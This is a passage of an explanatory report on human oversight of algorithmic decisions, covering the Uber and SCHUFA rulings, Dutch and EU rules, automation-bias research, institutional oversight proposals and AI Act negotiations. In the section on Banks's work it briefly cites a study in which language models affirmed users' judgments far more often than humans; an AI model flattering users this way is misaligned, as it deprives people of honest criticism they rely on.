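The fine does little to clarify how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found no human involvement. The authority's treatment of temporary suspensions matters more. Uber's defence was that a person reviewed the case before any permanent deactivation, but a driver whose account is blocked can't earn in the meantime. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". If the courts agree, a careful human review afterwards won't excuse an automatic suspension. The courts may not rule on this soon, and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reported that neither side had published the full decision.

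In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, a company could meet those conditions even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier for companies to automate decisions openly, so they would have less reason to employ people mainly to make decisions look human.

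### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Amsterdam judges asked what the reviewers had done, whereas in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice asked how much the machine's output had determined the result.

SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained only the basics and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

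The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. According to Biber, the Court's Advocate General had earlier recommended this result and saw the lender's own step in such cases as purely formal.

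The main argument for the ruling is that without it, people might get no explanation of their scores. The lender takes the final decision but may not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency knows, but would owe no explanation if it had not decided anything. The Court made the agency answerable by treating the score itself as a decision. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain an individual score.

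The SCHUFA ruling fits awkwardly with the 2018 guidelines. A loan officer could have full authority, read every file and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. She might pass the guidelines' test while the score remained an automated decision under the ruling. The Court did not quantify "strongly", so it's unclear how often she would have to disagree with the score to change that.

The ruling could also apply to the recruiter's employer if it buys its scores from an outside firm. If a low score nearly always leads to rejection, the outside firm may be taking automated decisions about applicants, whatever the recruiter does afterwards. It is less clear that the same reasoning applies when one company both produces the score and acts on it, as Uber did. The gap that worried the Court doesn't arise there, because that company holds all the information and people can request it.

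### The Dutch criteria

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tried to turn the 2018 test into something an organisation could use. In March 2025 it published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, with questions about the people who review decisions (whom it calls "assessors"), the technology, the working process and the organisation's governance.

An assessor should be able to use information that the algorithm lacks. In one example from the draft, software flags a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, and a person notices that the worker had a dental appointment. If assessors have no room to consider such facts, the decision may still be solely automated. Assessors also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The authority suggests asking whether they could make the decision without the algorithm. If no one person has both the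 subject and technical knowledge, it proposes a team.

The draft covers what assessors see on screen in unusual detail. A red risk score can suggest guilt before the assessor has read anything, and a label such as "potential fraudster" can bias how they read the rest of the file. The authority suggests having assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, then comparing the two. An organisation can also mix in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not flag, so that assessors can't assume every file is suspicious.

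Checking a finished output is generally less meaningful than contributing earlier, though a thorough analysis at the end can still count. The authority declined to set a minimum time per case because the time needed depends on context, but it warned against daily targets. On this approach, the few seconds the recruiter spends on each CV are not automatically unlawful, but her employer would have to explain why they are enough for a decision about someone's job.

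Formal authority to overrule an algorithm is not enough either. In another example, a manager sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system. Assessors may also avoid overruling an algorithm if they expect to be punished for mistakes. Uber's requirement that two people agree would not have ruled out most of these problems, because it shows who could approve a deactivation but not what they saw, how long they had or how often they refused.

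The authority described the draft as a tool and not a checklist, so it is less useful to a company that wants to know in advance whether it complies. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce but also easier to get around, since an employer could make staff wait 60 seconds before clicking "approve". The draft also acknowledges that people have their own biases and sometimes wrongly distrust a good algorithm. It warns that even excellent human intervention can distract from the fact that the decision itself is unethical.

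The authority had asked respondents what obstacles assessors face in practice, and it issued its guidance on 23 July 2025. Sourcepoint's *California CPPA Adopts Final ADMT Regulations as Netherlands Issues Human Intervention Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance as still a tool for those who design and carry out human intervention. According to PPC Land, nearly two in five Dutch residents in a survey the authority published in April 2026 didn't know they had a right to ask for human intervention.

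### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted separate rules for platform workers in October 2024. Under Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exceptions for consent or contracts. It protects self-employed people as well as employees, and it covers suspensions, so a platform could no longer defend an automatic block by arguing that it was brief.

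Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. They need the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which addresses the fear of punishment that the Dutch authority described. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. This is a form of institutional oversight that Article 22 lacks.

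Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a human review of decisions that software takes or supports. Because this includes decisions that software only supports, a platform must still explain the decision when a person made the final choice, which removes much of the incentive to involve someone just for show. Workers can discuss the decision with a contact person. If they ask for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If it suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

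The directive still doesn't define what it means for a human to "take" a decision, so an employee could approve a list of suspensions as quickly as the recruiter approves rejections. The directive also doesn't require the platform to speak to the driver first, although an interview distinguished the losing driver's case from the other three in Amsterdam. Courts will probably have to apply the GDPR test instead.

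European trade unions had campaigned mainly for a presumption that platform workers are employees, but also for limits on management by algorithm. The ADCU, whose members had spent years in court over rights they already had on paper, was more worried about enforcement. In 2023, while the directive was still being negotiated, Farrar predicted that it would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments got serious about enforcing the rules.

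Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Drivers generally can't rely on a directive against a private company, so where a government has missed the deadline they must use Article 22 and whatever national law already offers. Spain, for example, has required companies since 2021 to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions, but that rule doesn't require a person to decide dismissals. The British drivers who brought the Amsterdam cases get no protection from the directive for work in Britain, which has left the EU and since replaced Article 22 with its own rules.

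## Government algorithms: do policies that require human oversight work?

The Dutch courts examined whether anyone at Uber had really reviewed the drivers' cases, but not whether a real review leads to better decisions. Most laws on human oversight assume that it does. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, compared that assumption with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms.

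He used "human oversight" narrowly to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This includes a judge who sees a risk score before setting bail, but not an auditor who examines a year of bail decisions.

### The 41 policies

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, followed leads from academic articles and news stories, and looked up documents on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. One kind predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The other, used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home because of neglect or abuse. He kept the 41 documents that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm. These were 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on the risk assessments.

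It isn't a random sample. Ten of the documents are there because the tools were notorious, so the proportions say little about policy worldwide. The survey is more useful for showing which ideas recur. Green sorted the documents by their central principle and found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. The GDPR's Article 22 is the best-known example, and Kenya and South Africa have similar default bans. Brazil allows such decisions but gives people rights when they are subject to one.
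- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. All ten risk-assessment documents belong here.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". The EU guidelines of 2018 that warned against fabricated involvement are also in this group.

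None of the seven policies defines "meaningful" precisely. Green found three recurring elements: the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information without depending on the output.

### Why the policies might make things worse

Green's argument has four steps:

1. People can't reliably catch or correct an algorithm's mistakes, whichever approach a policy takes.
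2. Policymakers and the public assume that they can, so a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe to use.
3. When the algorithm causes harm, the overseer takes the blame, and the people who built and bought it escape.
4. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as the main safeguard.

Most of his evidence concerns the first step. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover many of the most contested cases, because judges and child welfare workers already make the final decision. They also give agencies an incentive to add a token reviewer. Many of these laws let people request a human review afterwards, but that helps only those who know about the right and are able to wait.

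People overseeing an algorithm can trust it too much or overrule it for bad reasons. Police in London overseeing live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often overrule risk assessments, frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Whether the extra detention is a mistake depends partly on what one thinks bail is for, but the racial gap is hard to defend on any view.

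Green argues that adding the word "meaningful" doesn't solve this. Judges can already overrule risk scores. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes makes people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. People who see a risk score also give more weight to risk than to other considerations, apparently without noticing.

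His main example of false security is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they used their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about COMPAS. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating, because courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if a score may change one, the judge's discretion does little to remove the doubts about its accuracy.

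The second step has better evidence behind it than one court case. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists for general readers, describes strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to see AI adopted, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. This supports Green on public opinion, though it doesn't show that any particular agency bought a bad system because a human would be watching it.

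### Who takes the blame

In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But Green points out that the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had also chosen to use it in a largely Black city, although such systems were known to perform worse on Black faces.

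The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who had helped to coin "liability sponge", gave this pattern a better-known name in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even one they had little control over, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators received much of the blame, although someone else had designed the light.

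Operators can still be at fault, as the poor investigation in Detroit shows. Green wouldn't make them immune from blame, but he would judge them by whether they could reasonably have been expected to do the job and whether the agency should have been using the system at all.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in advertising. By analogy with greenwashing, "humanwashing" means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system favourably without disclosing its possible downsides. "In the loop" made literal sense in robotics, where a machine's sensors send information to a controller, instructions flow back, and a person can be part of that circuit. Software that scores benefit claims has no such circuit. In ordinary speech, keeping colleagues in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to do anything.

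The authors suggest that anyone who meets the phrase ask whether the person is involved while the system is learning or while it is making decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether anyone has shown that they have it. For the recruiter who approves every rejection, the answer to the last question is probably no. The paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how common humanwashing is. The authors also treat a human with no evident effect as a likely sign of humanwashing. This seems slightly harsh, since the organisation may never have checked for an effect.

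*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation, but often followed the tool. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS thinks the organisation should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

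### What people do when the machine is wrong

The best-known experiment on this since Green's article is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. For each scan, a supposed AI system suggested a rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

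| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also rejected some correct suggestions, since they rated only about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right.

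The figures can't be applied to hospitals. The AI was simulated, nobody's health depended on the answers, and its 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the clinical evidence. The experiment shows that trained specialists can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A rule that requires human review of every positive result would not fix this, because an overseer who checks only what the system flags will not find these cases.

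Training is the usual remedy, and the AI Act relies on it, but a recent randomised trial gives some reason to doubt that it is enough. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy before working through six written cases with a language model available. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether training helps, only that trained doctors can still be misled. In another experiment, doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice did about as much harm either way, so part of the problem may be how people take advice in general.

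These studies measure medical accuracy, but many oversight laws also aim to prevent discrimination. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment that tested whether human oversight does this. It asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system discriminated, and the researchers had programmed another to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either version, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair version were less biased by gender but still reflected the participants' own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to overrule a recommendation.

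This experiment is probably the most relevant to the recruiter. Its participants came from her profession, and the choice of algorithm reduced discrimination more than the presence of a human did.

### Does adding a person help on average?

An experiment that plants errors will make overseers look bad, so a fairer test compares how the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured all three, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate comparisons. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

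People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The gap was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (−0.27), the kind most overseers face. On creative tasks such as writing, people with AI did better than either alone (0.19), though this gain could be due to chance.

The result depended largely on who was better at the task. If people were better, the combination outperformed both people and the AI alone (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the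 time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

This is awkward for governments, which often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. Green had already used older research on automation to make the same point, that oversight means having people check a system that was adopted because it outperforms them.

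Wilson and colleagues go further and infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow, because the loss is measured against what the AI would have achieved alone, so a better AI can increase the loss without making outcomes worse. The people judging hotel reviews were still far more accurate with the AI than without it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. They used AI agents to search the literature and extract the data, and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure is based on only 171 comparisons. The pattern is the same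 even though generative AI is far more capable than most of the systems in the earlier analysis.

Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations. That is some evidence against Green's pessimism about explanations, and it differs from the 2024 analysis, which found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that both findings are correlations and could reflect other features of the experiments.

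These findings don't quite settle whether oversight works in the sense that laws intend, because averages weigh all errors of the same kind equally, however serious they are. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy by a percentage point but stops one disastrous decision a month may be well worth having, yet she would be counted as a loss in these figures. The figures are still evidence against the common claim that a person and a machine together are bound to do better than either alone.

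### Where people did improve outcomes

The best example from government comes from a tool in Green's own survey, the Allegheny County system, which showed staff some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where overruling the system required a supervisor's approval. Green cites the study as an exception. Unlike the recruiter who sees a name and a score for a few seconds, the staff knew things that the score didn't reflect, above all what the caller had just told them about the child, and they had experience making the same decision themselves.

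Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that experts and AI can work well together. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted scans by risk, so that most needed only one reader. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, against 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would suggest that readers had missed something, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76).

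The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working alone. It shows that automation bias needn't cancel out the benefits of a good system. It can't show that the humans improved on the AI, because it had no group in which the AI decided by itself.

These radiologists may have done much better than the 27 in the earlier experiment because the Swedish system was real and presumably made far fewer errors. Sánchez suggests that its output was also easier to check, because it pointed to a spot on an image, which a radiologist can check quickly. To check a proposed diagnosis, a doctor has to do much of the reasoning again. In a trial with 50 American doctors and difficult written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez regards this second explanation as a hypothesis, since neither trial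 tested it.

If the hypothesis is right, many government decisions are difficult to oversee. An official can't verify that a family has a 70% risk of something by looking at a marked area. She has to assess the family again, which takes the time that agencies often buy these systems to save.

Regular use of an AI system may weaken the skills that people need to correct it. A study of four Polish endoscopy centres looked at colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of them before the centres began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in patients could also explain the drop.

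Employers can control some of these conditions. For example, Green cites evidence that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and the Dutch data protection authority later recommended this practice too. Academics try to list such conditions more fully in their definitions of effective oversight. The draft European standard covers tests for automation bias in products.

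### Moving oversight up to the institution

Some failures only show up across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert for one patient can't detect these error rates.

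Green wants governments to answer such questions before they use an algorithm. His version of institutional oversight has two stages. In the first, the agency justifies its plans in writing. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the tool becomes. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment and how strong the evidence is that the algorithm is reliable. If a decision needs little individual judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can mostly or entirely automate it, and too much human involvement might even make the decision worse. If a decision needs a lot of individual judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without the algorithm. In the cases between these, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

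An agency that plans to rely on human overseers must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests running quick, cheap experiments with members of the public first, then experiments with the officials who will use the system. After launch, the agency should monitor the system, for instance by recording when staff overrule the algorithm and checking for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for public comment, as they already do with new regulations.

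Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports much of this but sees a limit to what evidence can show. An experiment can show whether overseers prevent injuries, but it is much harder to show that they protect fundamental rights to a satisfactory degree, because people disagree about what a fair outcome is. A report full of test results could hide that disagreement by making its conclusions look certain.

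Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, starts from the assumption that overseers will fail, either because they lack the skill or because they have the wrong incentives. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it is made, such as a judge with a risk score, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Democracies have long built distrust of officials into their institutions through elections, courts and the separation of powers, and he derives six principles for AI oversight from that tradition:

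- justification: an organisation gives reasons for its oversight arrangements and shows that the overseers are competent, with tests where possible;
- periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client;
- collective decisions: several people decide, which limits the effect of one person's bias or bad motives;
- limited powers: oversight bodies check each other, and none can take over the whole field;
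- accountability: people affected can complain, appeal or sue;
- transparency: the public can find out how the oversight works, how well it performs and whether it relies on AI itself.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates often is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a system works. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. Laux is sceptical of the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, if its purpose is to improve accuracy. A pair is nearly always too small for individual errors to cancel out, so he would add a third person.

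Both writers concentrate on rules and procedures, whereas Isabella Banks's *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) looks at the people around the overseer. Banks argues that professionals develop expertise through their dealings with others rather than simply possessing it, so how well they oversee an AI system depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected by their decisions.

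AI can weaken these relationships. An official with a precise-looking score may no longer ask a colleague for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and worries that people who get used to such agreement will tolerate less criticism. Stronger ties between professionals and developers would help, since professionals know where the data is misleading and developers can act on that knowledge.

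Her account explains some of the earlier results well. The staff in Allegheny County had spoken to the caller, and the only Uber driver who lost in the Amsterdam appeal court was the one Uber had interviewed. Her account is less useful to an inspector, because it sets no minimum amount of contact, and nobody seems to have tested whether closer relationships lead to fewer errors.

Research on courts considers both individual and institutional oversight. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, finds that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a task for individual judges alone, and proposes another way to involve them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) similarly argues for dedicated oversight bodies, because judges may lack full control over the systems they would have to supervise.

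### Institutions can rubber-stamp too

One objection is that a committee can approve things as thoughtlessly as a recruiter can. The hospitals that used the sepsis model had managers and procurement procedures, yet they missed its failures for years.

Britain's 2020 exam grades are an example of oversight by committee that changed nothing. After the pandemic forced Britain to cancel exams, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. About 40% of students received lower grades than predicted, and disadvantaged students were disproportionately affected. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to the EDPS.

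Green's proposal partly answers this objection, because his reviewers would have the power that Ofqual's advisers lacked. If the system later failed, the agency's report would also show who decided to adopt it and on what evidence, making it harder to blame a junior official.

Laux would answer that nobody should trust the institutions either. His principles apply to auditors as well as front-line staff, and he wants several oversight bodies with similar technical skill, so that each can challenge the others. This guards against capture better than Green's single vote of approval. But it is expensive, and a small town that wants to use one algorithm is unlikely to find several qualified bodies to check it.

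The weakest point of both proposals is the lack of evidence that they work. Green wants agencies to assume that human oversight is ineffective unless they can prove otherwise, but he reports no results from the Cambridge ordinance or any similar scheme. He also accepts that meaningful public participation is still an unsolved problem. Laux derives his principles from democratic theory and says several of their effects are uncertain. A council without technical staff could well approve a report it doesn't understand. By Green's own standard, governments should try institutional oversight on a few algorithms and measure what it catches before they rely on it as the main safeguard.

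## Negotiating the EU AI Act: what civil society and industry asked of human oversight

While Green was warning governments not to rely on individual overseers, the EU was negotiating a law that would require them for every high-risk system. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, where national governments negotiate, and the European Parliament each wrote amendments before agreeing on the text that became law in 2024.

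Campaigners and trade associations lobbied throughout the negotiations. Industry wanted duties that companies could carry out. The largest civil-society coalition said almost nothing about the overseer and instead asked for rights for people affected by AI systems.

### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's version of Article 14 required overseers to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. Taken literally, this was impossible for much of modern AI, since even the engineers who train a large neural network can't fully explain what it does, let alone a recruiter who uses it.

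France, which chaired the Council's negotiations in early 2022, circulated a softer version that January. In its note to other governments, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), France said it wanted to make clear that the technical requirements fall on the provider, and to ensure that they were "not too excessive, depending on the circumstances". The draft also appears to have dropped "fully". France softened the rules on training data in a similar way, because data can "never be completely free of errors".

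Parliament approved its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Parliament also dropped "fully", but chose a different replacement.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | "be aware of and sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "properly understand" the relevant ones |
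| Stopping the system | a stop button or similar procedure | a halt in a safe state, unless stepping in would increase the risks or harm performance | a halt in a safe state |
| Confirming a biometric match | at least two people | at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority | at least two such people, separately, with exceptions |

The law firm Schoenherr's annotated copy of the near-final text (2024) attributes the clause containing "properly" to the Council's position. The change made the duty achievable, since almost any provider would have failed a test of full understanding. It also made the duty harder to enforce, because nobody yet knows what would fall short of proper understanding. A sensible reading is that the recruiter should know, for example, that her software marks down people with gaps in their careers, but need not know how it calculates each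 score.

Parliament did more than the other institutions to support overseers. Its amendments required deployers to ensure that overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the necessary resources. Much of this survives in Article 26 of the Act. But Parliament and the final Act also kept the Commission's protection of the deployer's discretion in "organising its own resources and activities" for oversight. An employer can therefore still decide how many CVs a recruiter must review in a day, as long as the recruiter has the competence, training, authority and support that the Act requires.

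### Two people for a face match

The two-person rule is the only part of Article 14 that sets a number. It covers remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a person's face. The Commission proposed that nobody should act on a match until at least two people had verified and confirmed it. A false match can lead to an arrest, as it did for Robert Williams in Detroit.

France added the word "separately" to make the two-person verification rule effective. Without it, a second officer could simply sign off on the first one's conclusion, and two people would provide little more protection than one. The system's logs must also identify the people who verified each result, so an inspector can check that there were two. The logs don't have to record how long each person looked.

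In the final text, the requirement for separate verification by two people doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's amendments contained this exception, so it presumably came from the governments in the Council. A second check can be hard to arrange when officers are searching urgently for a suspect or a border post has few staff, but in these settings a wrong match can also make someone lose their freedom or their chance of asylum. Under the exception, a single officer may be enough to confirm a match, though the rest of Article 14 still applies. Laux had doubted that even two people would make much difference to accuracy.

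### What the campaigners asked for

In November 2021 a coalition published a joint statement on the proposed AI Act. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, drafted the statement with organisations including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Poland's Panoptykon Foundation. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* lists 115 signatories, although the figure in the statement is 114. Several groups from the Uber disputes signed, among them the drivers' union ADCU, Worker Info Exchange and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme.

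The statement, EDRi's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), sets out nine goals, and none of them concerns the overseer. The groups didn't mention Article 14 or ask for overseers to have more training, time or authority. Their main demands were that:

- deployers assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before each new use, and register the use and the results in a public EU database;
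- people learn when a deployer uses a high-risk system on them, and can get a clear explanation of decisions taken with its help;
- people have an effective remedy, individually or as a group, and public-interest organisations can file complaints that authorities must investigate;
- the EU ban some uses outright, including remote biometric identification in public spaces, emotion recognition, predictive policing and certain kinds of profiling of migrants.

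The right to an explanation would have filled a gap in the GDPR by covering decisions that a person made with a machine's assistance. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court had rejected the Uber drivers' claim under the GDPR because it accepted that people had made the decisions.

A second statement followed on 12 July 2023, as the institutions began their final negotiations, with 150 signatory organisations according to ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people’s rights* (2023). The full text, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, again does not mention the overseer and uses "oversight" only for outside scrutiny of governments and companies. The groups now also wanted deployers to involve affected people in the impact assessment, and people to have the right to have someone represent them in a complaint.

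The 2023 statement links to papers in which individual groups covered parts of this programme in more detail. AlgorithmWatch wrote about the public database, Panoptykon about transparency for people affected by AI, and Access Now about banning emotion recognition. EDRi proposed amendments on deployers' duties, rights and redress.

The joint statements don't explain why they leave out the overseer, but the coalition's view of power is a likely reason. Digital rights experts had told Computer Weekly (*Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act*) that the proposal failed to address the imbalance of power between technology firms and the people subject to their systems. An overseer doesn't change that balance much, because she works for the organisation that uses the system. Sarah Chander of EDRi told the magazine that the minimum changes needed were wider bans, impact assessments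 by deployers and redress for people harmed.

### What industry asked for

DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for the digital industry, published its first response in August 2021. It supported the focus on high-risk uses but wanted requirements "better tailored to what companies can actually do". Its main example was the demand for error-free training data. It mentioned oversight only in a list of other requirements with "similar problems", without explaining them.

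DIGITALEUROPE had more to say about who should carry the duties. It argued that a provider "cannot reasonably foresee all potential uses" of its system, and that only the organisation using it can manage many of the obligations. The provider of a hiring tool, for instance, can build a button that lets a recruiter override a score, but can't control whether her manager discourages her from pressing it. DIGITALEUROPE wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract. It also argued that providers often can't assess risks to fundamental rights, which it called "more subjective and use case specific" than risks to safety.

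The EDRi coalition had started from nearly the same premise, writing that providers "cannot comprehensively assess the full potential impact" of a system before anyone uses it. But it concluded that deployers should have legal duties that would help the people affected hold them to account. A contract between a software company and an employer can settle which of them trains the recruiter, but it normally gives a rejected applicant no rights.

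Other trade associations mainly wanted Parliament to keep the Commission's proposal as it was. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* reported that fourteen of them, including the carmakers' association ACEA and the software group BSA, worried about departing "significantly" from the Commission's text. Keeping that text for Article 14 would have meant keeping "fully understand", which was stricter for companies than anything Parliament proposed in its place.

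By October 2023 DIGITALEUROPE (2023) also wanted human oversight to count in deciding whether a system was high-risk. It asked negotiators to combine Parliament's "significant risk" criterion with an enhanced version of "the Council's condition on human oversight". A company that kept a person sufficiently in charge might then avoid the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The 150 organisations wanted to delete the extra step because it would let developers judge for themselves whether their systems were risky enough to regulate.

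Neither side got everything it wanted. The Act kept the extra step as a narrow exemption for systems that do only limited tasks, but providers must document their reasons for using it, and having a human in the process isn't enough to qualify.

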